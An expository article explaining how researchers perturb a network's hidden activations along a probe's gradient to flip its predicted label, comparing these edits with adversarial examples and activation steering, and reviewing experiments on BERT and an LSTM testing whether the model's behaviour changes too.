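# Gradient-based perturbations of hidden activations that change a probe's predicted label, and how they compare with adversarial examples

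## What is a probe, and what does its gradient say about an activation?

Gradient-based perturbation of activations is a technique for studying the inside of a neural network. Researchers first train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing that input. For example, a probe might predict whether a sentence has a singular or a plural subject. The gradient of the probe's prediction then gives the small change to the activations that shifts the prediction most. A researcher can make that change, let the network continue from the altered activations, and check whether its output shifts as well. The technique dates from 2018 and uses mathematics from older work on explaining classifiers' predictions and on fooling classifiers.

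### One sentence inside a language model

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. It illustrates them with the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The correct verb is "locks" rather than "lock" because the subject, "boy", is singular, even though the nearer noun, "keys", is plural. On test sentences from Wikipedia, BERT gave the correct verb form the higher probability 98.62% of the time.

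BERT is a transformer, the same broad kind of network that underlies today's chat assistants. It first converts each word, and a placeholder in the gap, into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (768 in the standard version). Twelve layers then update these vectors in turn. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). First, an attention module adds information from other positions, so information about "boy" can reach the gap four places later. Then a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time, adds new combinations of the information already there. Apart from some rescaling, the vector after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

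An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one position while the network processes one sentence. At the last layer, BERT predicts the missing verb from the activation at the gap alone. After an earlier layer, attention can still bring in the grammatical number of "boy" from elsewhere in the sentence, so later layers may undo a change to h at the gap.

### Reading the subject's number

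To build a probe for the subject's number, a researcher runs the network on many sentences, stores each activation at the gap with the label "singular" or "plural", and fits a classifier to these pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "linear classifier probe" for the simplest version, and found that the classes became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. In BERT's last layer, Canby and colleagues could predict the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and, from the same vector, the number of a distracting noun just before the gap, like "keys", with 88.4% accuracy.

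A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The outcome is a score for a class, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their total. The resulting p(c | h), the probability the probe gives to class c when it receives activation h, is the class posterior. With two classes only the difference between the logits matters, so a single logit is enough:

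z = w · h + b, and p(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the vector of weights and b is the constant. The label flips where z is zero and the posterior is one half. More flexible probes put one or more nonlinear layers between h and the logits, but they also output a class posterior. This posterior measures the probe's confidence, and BERT does not compute it.

### Why the gradient is the steepest direction

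Suppose the probe labels the activation h "singular". The gradient of the posterior p(plural | h), written ∇p, gives the direction in which a small change to h would raise it most. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in h. Each slope is the rate at which the posterior rises when that number increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training a network, also computes these slopes if one differentiates with respect to the activation instead of the weights.

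For a small change δ, the effects of the separate slopes simply add up:

p(c | h + δ) ≈ p(c | h) + ∇p(c | h) · δ

The last term is a dot product, equal to the length of the gradient times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. If the length of δ is fixed, the term is largest when δ points the same way as the gradient, because the cosine then reaches its maximum of 1. A small step in that direction raises the posterior, a step of the same length in the opposite direction lowers it by as much, and a small step at a right angle to the gradient hardly changes it.

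In an example with two numbers, the probe's weights w are (3, 4) and the current logit is −1, so the posterior p for "plural" is 0.27. For a linear probe with two classes, the gradient of p is p(1 − p)w, here about (0.59, 0.79). A step of length 0.1 in that direction raises the posterior to 0.38. A step of the same length along the first coordinate raises it only to 0.33, and one along (4, −3), at a right angle to the weights, leaves it at 0.27. A step slightly longer than 0.2 along the gradient flips the label. With 768 numbers the arithmetic is the same, but there are 767 independent directions in which a step leaves the posterior unchanged.

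The steepest direction for a linear probe is w everywhere, but a nonlinear probe's gradient changes direction as h moves, so the best direction for a small change can be a poor one for a larger change. The steepest direction also depends on how one measures the size of a change. The argument above uses straight-line distance. Capping the change in each coordinate instead leads to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every coordinate by the same amount.

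### From input features to hidden activations

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) introduced the use of this gradient to explain a single prediction. Most methods at the time ranked features by their importance across a whole dataset. For a classifier with two classes, the paper's "explanation vector" is the gradient of the positive class's probability with respect to the input, evaluated at the input being explained. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the entry's size shows how strongly.

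Their best evidence comes from chemistry. They described 6,512 compounds by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a classifier on 2,000 of them to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA, and computed the explanation vector for each of the other 4,512. They checked ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations, and nine had positive gradients. The tenth was rare in the data. All five substructures known to have the opposite effect had negative gradients. Epoxides, a group of oxygen-containing substructures, generally make a compound mutagenic, but not in steroids. The epoxide entry for steroids was just below zero, an exception that a single global ranking of features would have hidden.

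The same paper shows where the method fails. Baehrens and colleagues moved images of handwritten digits along their explanation vectors, keeping to the initial direction without recomputing the gradient. Many "twos" gained the strokes needed to become "eights", but some "eights" never became "twos". The gradient can also vanish. Where the class probability is at a peak, the second derivatives still identify an axis that matters, but not which way to move along it. Where the probability is completely flat, the second derivatives don't identify an axis either.

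An explanation vector is a gradient that explains the classifier it comes from, including that classifier's mistakes. This suited Baehrens and colleagues in 2009 because they were studying the classifier itself. It is awkward for probes, because someone who trains a probe on BERT wants to learn about BERT, but the gradient explains the probe.

The gradient is also hard to interpret for hidden activations because their coordinates have no labels like "epoxide", which a chemist could compare with known chemistry. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation singles out individual coordinates in the running vector to which transformer layers add their results, so a meaningful feature may lie along any direction. Inspecting the gradient's entries one by one is therefore not much use.

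One can apply the change and see what happens. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did this with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in order. They paused it just after the subject of a sentence and computed the gradient of a number probe's error with respect to the activations. Then they moved the activations slightly towards the correct label and let the network continue to the verb. This is a gradient-based intervention. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, later used the same kind of intervention in BERT, with probes for the grammatical structure of whole sentences.

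### The probe and the rest of the network

It helps to picture the network cut in two at some layer, as Tucker and colleagues do. The lower part turns the sentence into an activation h. Two separate functions then take h as their input:

- The probe maps h to a label, "singular" or "plural".
- The rest of the network, or downstream network, maps h to an output, here a probability for each word that could fill the gap.

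Computing the gradient above uses only the probe, not the network's later layers. Tucker and colleagues therefore distinguish the features of h that the probe uses from those that the later layers use, and treat the overlap between them as an empirical question.

Training a probe does not guarantee that it relies on the same parts of the activation as the network does. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, lists this disconnect as one of probing's main limitations. The network is already trained when the probe's training begins, and the probe learns from labels without reference to the network's later predictions. In the toy case, suppose h has a third number, which alone determines the choice between "locks" and "lock", and the probe's weights are now (3, 4, 0). A step along these weights flips the probe's label to "plural" without changing the verb.

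Real cases are less clear-cut, but something similar could plausibly happen. Later layers may not use information that is still present in h. A probe may also detect a correlate of the property instead of the property itself. In the example sentence, the obvious candidate is the grammatical number of "keys". If subjects and nearby nouns tend to agree in number in the training sentences, a probe for the subject's number can get some of its accuracy from the nearby noun, and a step along its gradient will then change how the number of both nouns is represented.

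Recent measurements also suggest that the best direction for detecting a property is often a poor one for changing behaviour. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared several ways of finding a direction for a chosen concept, across 15 tasks and ten language models of 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Differences between average activations were best for detection, but gradients of the model's prediction error were better for changing the probability of the target word. Even when both methods intervened on activations, the gradient version had about twice the effect, provided the researchers first selected a suitable layer. Unlike a probe's gradient, these gradients run through the downstream network, so the result is not evidence in favour of probe gradients. The activation averages came from the position of the target word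 and the gradients from the position that predicts it. Drechsel and Herbold think this mismatch may explain part of the gap but not all of it.

### Attack, steering or evidence?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually by optimisation, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after they found barely visible changes that made a network label a variety of photographs as ostriches. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that even a linear classifier is vulnerable if its input has enough dimensions, because many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score.

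Activation steering changes a model's output by changing its activations while it runs. The usual method is to add a steering vector, a direction that is the same for every input, multiplied by a chosen strength. The vector can be the difference between average activations for wanted and unwanted behaviour, or the weight vector of a linear probe.

For a linear probe with two classes, the weight vector w gives the direction of both the explanation vector and the strongest small attack on the probe, and it can also serve as a steering vector. We can't tell from the mathematics which description fits. The central question about these perturbations is therefore whether a change that flips the probe's label reveals something the model uses or only a weakness of the probe. Giulianelli and colleagues describe the alternatives as features "actually used" by the network and "idiosyncrasies in the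 high dimensional spaces" that happen to correlate with the labels.

The two answers predict different things for the boy with the keys. If the model uses what the probe has found, a perturbation that moves the activation from "singular" to "plural" should make BERT favour "lock". If the perturbation has only exploited the probe, BERT should still favour "locks", which would show that the probe and the model rely on different features, at least for that change. A switch to "lock" is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended pathway.

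## How is the perturbation that changes the label most computed?

A label either flips or stays the same, so "the perturbation that changes the label most" can mean two things. It can be the perturbation of a fixed size that maximises the new label's probability, or the smallest perturbation that produces the new label. For a linear probe with two classes, both have the same direction, and a short formula gives it exactly. For a nonlinear probe, researchers have to search for the perturbation, and they may not find the best one.

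### The exact answer for a linear probe

The gradient of the posterior p for "plural" with respect to h is p(1 − p)w. This follows from the chain rule, because the slope of p with respect to the logit z = w · h + b is p(1 − p), and the gradient of z with respect to h is w. Since p(1 − p) is a positive number, the gradient always points in the direction of w, and h affects only its length.

To turn "singular" into "plural", a change δ has to raise the logit from its negative value z to zero, which means w · δ = −z. For a given length of δ, the most that w · δ can be is ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖, when δ points along w (‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, length). So no change shorter than |z| / ‖w‖ reaches the boundary, and exactly one change of that length does:

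δ = −(w · h + b)w / ‖w‖²

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an attack on image classifiers based on this formula. The step ends exactly on the boundary, where the posterior is one half, so the attack lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it. The formula also applies to a model's own output if its last step is linear.

If each coordinate may instead move by at most ε, the logit rises most when every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, because each contributes to the logit separately. This change, ε·sign(w), raises the logit by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The activation reaches the boundary when ε = |z| / ‖w‖₁. The change from "plural" to "singular" is −ε·sign(w).

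For example, if h = (1, 2), w = (3, −4) and b = 1, the logit is 3 − 8 + 1 = −4, and the posterior for "plural" is about 0.018. The length of w is 5, so the boundary is 4/5 = 0.8 away. The shortest change that reaches it is (0.48, −0.64), which moves the activation to (1.48, 1.36), where the logit is zero. If the change to each coordinate is capped instead, the smallest sufficient cap is 4/7, or about 0.57, because the absolute values of the weights sum to 7. The resulting change, (0.57, −0.57), has a Euclidean length of about 0.81, slightly more than the shortest change, but its largest coordinate change is 0.57 instead of 0.64.

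### Why a confident probe has almost no gradient

In this example p(1 − p) is about 0.018, so the posterior's gradient has a length of only 0.09, while the logit's gradient is w, with length 5. At a logit of −20, p(1 − p) is about two billionths. The posterior's gradient still points in the right direction, but steps proportional to it would barely change the activation. Following the logit's gradient avoids this problem because its length stays at 5.

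Another option is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to a chosen label. Most probes train on this loss anyway. It matters which label one chooses:

- The loss for the new label, "plural", has the gradient −(1 − p)w. Its length in the example is 4.9, and it stays near full strength until the probe starts to favour "plural".
- The loss for the current label, "singular", has the gradient pw. Its length is 0.09, so trying to increase this loss is as slow as following the posterior.

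Once the current label's logit leads by about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The weak gradient can then be computed as exactly zero, which leaves no direction for the perturbation.

Vanishing gradients have misled researchers into thinking that image classifiers were robust to attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a classifier that labelled 81.30% of unaltered small photographs correctly. An attack that increased the cross-entropy loss of the correct label reduced this only to 79.67%, while an attack based on differences between logits reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no label, also made the cross-entropy attack far more effective. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*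 (2020) describes a milder case, in which an attack succeeded every time with logits but 88.62% of the time with probabilities or cross-entropy.

### More than two classes

A linear probe with several classes has a weight vector w_k and a logit z_k for each class k. The logarithm of the posterior for class c is z_c minus the logarithm of Σ e^(z_k), summed over all classes. The gradient of the first term is w_c. The gradient of the second is the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by the classes' probabilities. Multiplying the difference by p_c turns the gradient of the logarithm into the gradient of the posterior:

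∇p_c = p_c(w_c − Σ p_k w_k)

When the probe is nearly certain of class a, the weighted average is close to w_a, so the best small step towards class c points roughly along w_c − w_a, perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. The posterior's gradient almost vanishes here too, because its factor p_c is close to zero. The gradient of the logarithm doesn't have this factor.

If any new label will do, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to the boundary with each other class k, (z_a − z_k) / ‖w_k − w_a‖, and choose the smallest. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose one class has a logit 2 below z_a and its weights differ from w_a by a vector of length 1, while another has a logit 3 below z_a and a difference of length 3. Their boundaries are at distances 2 and 1, so the class with the lower logit is nearer. If the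 researcher wants a particular label, moving to its boundary with class a may not be enough, because another class may have a higher logit than both at that point.

### When the best direction depends on the activation

The quadratic probe is the simplest nonlinear case. Its score is hᵀWh + w · h + b, where W is a symmetric matrix with a weight for each pair of coordinates. The gradient is 2Wh + w, which depends on h, so the direction that changes the score fastest can differ between two activations with the same label. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) uses a quadratic probe to steer language models.

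Zhu and Khalili also show what this gradient means if the activations in each class follow a normal distribution. Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the two class means, and V₊ and V₋ for the covariance matrices, which describe how activations vary within each class. The gradient of the best probe is then

V₊⁻¹(μ₊ − h) − V₋⁻¹(μ₋ − h)

The first term points towards the mean of the target class and the second away from the mean of the other class. Each gives more weight to directions in which its class varies little. If the two covariance matrices are equal, the terms containing h cancel and the direction becomes V⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) for every activation, as in the linear case.

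Many probes are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a probe's logits are linear within small regions of activation space, but the gradient changes abruptly at the border between regions, so the linear formula is exact only up to the first border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image classifiers were significantly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions. If probes behave similarly, the linear approximation is less accurate along the direction used to change the label than along random directions.

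DeepFool deals with this by repeating the linear step until the label flips. At each step, it replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current point and moves to the approximate boundary. This can overshoot. For example, a probe with the score h₁² + h₂² − 4 labels everything outside a circle of radius 2 "plural". At (1, 0), the score is −3 and the gradient is (2, 0), so the first step is (1.5, 0), which lands at (2.5, 0), well past the boundary. The procedure stops there because the label has flipped, although a step of length 1 would have reached the boundary.

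### FGSM, PGD and search with Adam

Researchers have mainly used three procedures on probes. All three change only the activation and keep the probe's weights fixed. They differ in how many gradients they compute and whether they limit the size of the change.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses a single gradient:

1. Choose a target label and a limit ε for each coordinate.
2. Run the probe on h and compute the cross-entropy loss for the target label.
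3. Use backpropagation to compute the loss's gradient with respect to h.
4. Subtract ε from every coordinate where the gradient is positive, and add ε where it is negative.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the perturbed activation as h′ = h − ε·sign(∇L), where h is the original activation, L is the loss for the target label, and ε is the limit on how much each coordinate can change. It takes a single step of size ε. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Their example classifier distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when FGSM changed each pixel by a quarter of its range.

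The minus sign in the formula is easy to get wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to increase the loss for the correct label, so their formula has a plus sign. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the version that lowers the loss for a target label, which has a minus sign. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, applied both FGSM and PGD to probes of BERT. They describe the step as minimising the loss for the target label, but their printed formula has a plus sign. Implementing that formula as printed, with an ordinary loss, will push the probe's prediction away from the target.

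Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient each time:

1. Start from h, or from a random point within ε of h in every coordinate.
2. Compute the gradient of the target label's loss at the current point.
3. Move each coordinate by a small step α against the sign of its gradient.
4. Return any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value to that limit. This is the projection.
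5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, T.

If a coordinate starts at 1.00 and may change by at most 0.10, and a step takes it to 1.13, the projection returns it to 1.10. If the limit is on straight-line distance instead, the projection shortens the whole change to length ε. Davies and colleagues tried several settings and found that α = ε/10 with T = 40 affected the probe's accuracy most consistently across their tasks.

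On a linear probe with two classes, this version of PGD finds the same perturbation as FGSM but takes more steps. The signs of the gradient never change, so if PGD starts from h, every coordinate reaches its limit after ten steps and the other thirty have no effect. The extra steps help only if the gradient changes direction between steps. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) also recomputes the gradient of an MLP probe's logits at each step, to steer a model.

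The third procedure has no limit on distance. Tucker and colleagues used it to change the grammatical structure that a probe read from BERT:

1. Make a copy of the activations.
2. Compute the probe's loss for the desired structure.
3. Update the copy with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate.
4. Stop when the loss has failed to improve for a set number of updates in a row.

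They used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a patience of 5,000 updates. Brief trials with a patience as low as 50 gave similar results. One search took less than a minute on a desktop graphics card. Adam divides a running average of each coordinate's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so even small gradients produce steps of roughly the learning rate. Ten thousand updates in the same direction could move a coordinate by about 1, ten times the limit Davies and colleagues chose for their main experiments.

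The stopping rule matters more here than in PGD because nothing else limits the change. Tucker and colleagues' probes predicted quantities such as the distance between two words in a parse tree, and the loss for such a prediction can reach its minimum at a finite activation. The cross-entropy loss of a linear probe has no such minimum. It keeps falling as the logit grows, so an optimiser without a stopping rule will continue long after the label has flipped. One can stop at the flip, or stop once the loss falls below a threshold. One can also add a term to the loss that penalises distance from the original activation. According to Carlini and Wagner, Szegedy and colleagues used such a penalty in their original attack on images, and repeated the search with different penalties to find the smallest change that still worked.

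Davies and colleagues criticise the unlimited search because it may damage the activation indiscriminately. Their own method has a different weakness. Their probes read two BERT vectors joined end to end, one from the gap and one from a candidate word. The attack changed both, but only the altered gap vector went back into BERT, so half of the change that moved the probe never reached the model.

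### AutoAttack, and why nothing guarantees the best answer

PGD depends on a step size that someone has to choose, and on a loss whose gradient may vanish. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove both weaknesses. It runs four attacks and counts a success if any of them changes the label:

- The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.
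- The second is the same algorithm with a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so rescaling the logits has no effect.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, using linear approximations of the boundary as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 attempts.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random image classifiers whose designers had published their accuracy under attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Using a variety of attacks was important, since on one classifier the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four attacks did.

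Canby and colleagues ran AutoAttack, FGSM and PGD on their BERT probes. Parts of AutoAttack don't work on a probe for grammatical number that has only two classes, "singular" and "plural". Its loss based on a ratio of logit differences needs at least three classes, and the targeted version of that loss in the standard package needs at least four. The plain difference between the two logits is a natural substitute, though it depends on their scale.

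None of these methods guarantees the best perturbation for a nonlinear probe. The gradient methods follow the slope at the current point and may stop at a local optimum, while random search may never try the best change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the problem of local optima in image classifiers by starting PGD from 100,000 random points within the limit for each of five images. The final losses for each image were very similar, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that PGD usually does about as well as any gradient method could. They could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

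The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Some of the successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image. If the same holds for probes, many quite different perturbations will flip a label about equally well, but they may affect BERT differently. An experimenter who runs the search once tests only one of these perturbations, so it would be worth repeating the search from other starting points.

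*SuperDeepFool* (2023) explains that the smallest perturbation that changes the label must meet the decision boundary at a right angle. This gives a partial check on methods that look for the smallest change. DeepFool's perturbations often fail it, so SuperDeepFool adds a projection step to correct the angle. A perturbation that passes may still not be the smallest, because the boundary may be closer somewhere else.

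A successful search therefore gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and a failed one doesn't show that no perturbation would change the label. This is usually good enough for an intervention, which needs to change the label but doesn't need the smallest perturbation that does so. It is not good enough for claiming that one property is "closer to flipping" than another, because the choice of method can easily distort the comparison. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations that averaged about 0.2% of the image's L2 norm with DeepFool and 4.7% with FGSM. Part of that gap comes from measuring both in L2 distance, which FGSM does not try to minimise.

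### How large is a change of 0.112?

Canby and colleagues tried 29 limits, ε, on how much each coordinate could change, from 0.005 to 5.0. In BERT's last layer, all three attacks scored best on the study's overall measure of reliability at ε = 0.112. If each of d coordinates moves by ε, the squared changes add up to dε², so the perturbation's Euclidean length is ε√d. With BERT's 768 coordinates, a limit of 0.112 corresponds to a length of about 3.1, and the full range of limits corresponds to lengths from 0.14 to 139.

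The effect on a linear probe's logit grows even faster with the number of coordinates. Suppose all 768 weights have an absolute value of 0.05. Moving every coordinate by 0.112 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the logit by 4.3, enough to flip the label in the worked example. Moving each coordinate by the same amount but with a random sign gives a perturbation of the same length, yet typically changes the logit by only about 0.16.

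The language model may also be sensitive to the random change. Davies and colleagues found that even random changes with ε = 0.3, about 8.3 in Euclidean length, considerably damaged BERT's predictions. They settled on ε = 0.1 because larger values caused too much collateral damage and smaller values changed only a few predictions. This value is a practical compromise for one layer of two similar models, BERT and RoBERTa, and there is no reason to expect it to suit another network.

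A limit on the perturbation's size is easier to interpret for images, because pixels have a fixed range and researchers can choose a limit so small that people don't see the change. Activations have no fixed range, and people don't look at them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when they trained networks to resist perturbations of hidden layers with unbounded units, training made the activations very large, so that a perturbation of fixed size became relatively small.

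One remedy is to divide the length of the change by the length of the activation, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do for images. A change of length 3.1 is about 20% of an activation of length 15, but 3% of one of length 100. This ratio can still mislead if all activations share a large constant component, because they are then long but close together, and a change of 3% may take one far outside the range of the others.

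Comparing the change with the spread of the activations is therefore more informative. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.05 across many sentences and another has a standard deviation of 2, a change of 0.112 is more than two standard deviations in the first and about a twentieth of one in the second. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses this scale when estimating gradients. It moves activations by a quarter of a standard deviation along the 32 directions in which they vary most.

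Measuring distance in standard deviations also changes which direction is best. If V is the covariance matrix of the activations, the smallest change that reaches a linear probe's boundary becomes

δ = −zVw / (wᵀVw)

The best change now points along Vw instead of w. In the worked example, if the two coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the best change is (1.2, −0.1), which mostly changes the first coordinate, the one that varies more. This change is 0.63 standard deviations long. The earlier solution, (0.48, −0.64), is shorter in straight-line distance but 1.3 standard deviations long.

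Zhu and Khalili derive a linear probe from normal distributions, with weight vector w = V⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where V is the covariance within each class. The steepest direction for this probe depends on how one measures distance. It is w under Euclidean distance, but if one measures distance with V, the formula gives Vw, which is μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the class means.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares directions that range between these two without choosing a distance. It adjusts the strength of each direction so that all of them have the same side effect on the language model. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was, and the two differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested. The comparison needs the language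 model as well as the probe, because a side effect only appears once the altered activation has gone through the remaining layers.

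## When the probe's answer is changed, does the model's behaviour change too?

The model's behaviour often changes too, but this depends on the probe as well as the model. In experiments published between 2018 and 2023, editing activations along a probe's gradient changed which verb form a language model preferred, how it filled a gap in an ambiguous sentence, and which moves it proposed in a board game. In a question-answering model, the same kind of edit changed the probe's answer but hardly changed the model's, and later work traced much of that failure to the probe.

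### Correcting an LSTM at the subject noun

Giulianelli and colleagues used an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. After each word, every layer of an LSTM holds a hidden activation, which feeds the prediction, and a memory cell, which carries information forward. Other sets of numbers, called gates, control what the cell keeps, adds and releases.

They first used probes to find where agreement errors begin. When the LSTM went on to prefer the right verb, a probe on the second layer's hidden activation predicted the verb's number with 90% accuracy, averaged over the words of a sentence. When the LSTM preferred the wrong verb, the probe's accuracy was only 62%. The difference was already there at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, so the subject was a sensible place to intervene.

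For the intervention itself they trained four probes, one for the hidden activation and one for the memory cell in each layer. After the subject, they moved each activation against the gradient of its probe's error, towards the correct number, with a step size of 0.5. For a linear probe trained on cross-entropy, this update is

h′ = h + 0.5(y − p)w

where y is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and p is the probe's probability for "plural". The step is large when the probe is confidently wrong and almost zero when it is confidently right, so sentences that the probe already reads correctly hardly change.

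The test set contained 41 sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, plus nine nonsense versions of each. The nonsense versions replaced the original words with random words of the same grammatical type, so meaning could not help the model. With the intervention, the LSTM preferred the correct verb in 85.4% of the original sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of the nonsense sentences, up from 70.7%. The first rise is only three sentences, from 32 to 35 correct out of 41. The nonsense sentences are better evidence, with a rise from 261 to 279 correct out of 369.

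One example from Giulianelli and colleagues begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Without the intervention, the LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With it, "suggests" was roughly twice as probable as "suggest", while the scores of the words between the subject and the verb barely changed. On a small corpus, the intervention made no strong difference to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They didn't compare the edit with a random one of the same size, but a random edit would be more likely to lower agreement accuracy than to raise it.

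Probes also remained more accurate at later words than they were without the intervention, and in some cases the improvement grew as the sentence went on. The improvement also appeared in the gates, which the intervention did not edit directly. These results would be hard to explain if the edit had only exploited a quirk of the four probes, because the LSTM computed all these later values itself.

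The researchers supplied the correct label for every sentence, so 85.4% doesn't measure how well the LSTM predicts a verb's number on its own. The experiment tests whether the LSTM uses information about number when that information is added along a probe's gradient, and it seems to. A stricter test would also push singular subjects towards "plural" and check whether the LSTM starts making mistakes.

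### Choosing between two readings of a sentence

Tucker and colleagues did edit activations in both directions. They used ambiguous sentences, so each edit moved BERT towards one of two valid readings. They saw this as a difference from adversarial attacks. One set of 243 sentences had the form "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "was" if the woman saw the boy and only the dog was falling, or "were" if the boy and the dog were both falling.

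The probes read a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. A depth probe predicts how many links separate a word from the root of the tree, and a distance probe predicts how many links separate two words. Both were originally linear, and Tucker and colleagues added two-layer and three-layer nonlinear versions of the distance probe. They trained every type of probe on each of BERT-large's 24 layers. They then ran the search with Adam until the probe's loss stopped improving, put the edited activations back into the model, and measured how BERT divided its probability among a few candidate words such as "was" and "were".

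With the three-layer distance probe, BERT's predictions followed the parse. Edits towards the plural reading significantly raised the probability of plural words at layers including 6 to 14. From layer 4 to layer 21, they also gave plural words more probability than edits towards the singular reading did. This comparison is a good control because the two edits use the same sentence, probe and optimiser and differ only in their target, so general damage to the activations should affect both about equally.

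A second set of 60 sentences gave similar results. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the gap can take an adverb such as "immediately" if the vet ran, or a subject such as "she" if the dog scratched the vet. At layers 5 to 19, edits towards the adverb reading gave adverbs more probability than edits towards the subject reading did. In one example, BERT originally predicted "it" or "they", and an edit at layer 5 made words like "suddenly" more likely.

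The linear distance probe had a weaker effect than the nonlinear ones, and the depth probe had no consistent effect, although it was accurate. Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT seems to use a representation of syntax based on distances between words. They also questioned the common advice to keep probes simple, since perturbations made with the more flexible probes were better at changing behaviour.

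### Why the question-answering model barely responded

Tucker and colleagues ran the same experiment on a BERT model fine-tuned for question answering, which answers by selecting a span of the text. One of their inputs stated that "the smart women and rich men who were desperate" had bribed a judge, and asked who was desperate. The answer is either "the smart women and rich men" or just "rich men", depending on which words "who were desperate" describes. They measured how much probability the model assigned to answers starting in the first noun phrase, here "the smart women".

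The choice of layer affected this probability more than the choice of parse did. A second set of questions, such as who had the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", also showed no consistent effect.

This null result is informative because the experiment rules out the most obvious explanations. The probes were accurate on this model too, so its activations did contain the syntax. After the edits, the probes produced the intended parse trees. The same method had also just succeeded on another BERT model. A researcher looking only at probe accuracy would have treated the two models as equally syntactic, and only the intervention showed a difference between them. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the question-answering model may not use the syntax that the probes detect, but said they could not prove it.

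Another possibility is that the model uses syntax but reads it from a different part of the activation than the probe does. Suppose an activation contains the same number twice, as (a, a). The probe needs only one copy, and may by chance put all its weight on the second. If the later layers read only the first, an edit along the probe's gradient will change the probe's answer but not the model's output, and the experiment will give a false negative.

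In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation on the smaller BERT-base. They split each 768-number activation into two halves and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the parse tree. For a question-answering model, they estimated 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information) for the halves and 2.8 for the whole activation. Either half is almost as informative as both together, so the model stores much of this information more than once.

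To address this, they put a dropout layer in front of the probe. For each training batch, the layer sets a new random selection of the activation's numbers to zero. A probe that relies on one copy fails whenever dropout removes that copy, so it learns to spread its weight over all of them. The researchers switch dropout off before computing the edit, and the gradient then changes every copy the probe has learned to use.

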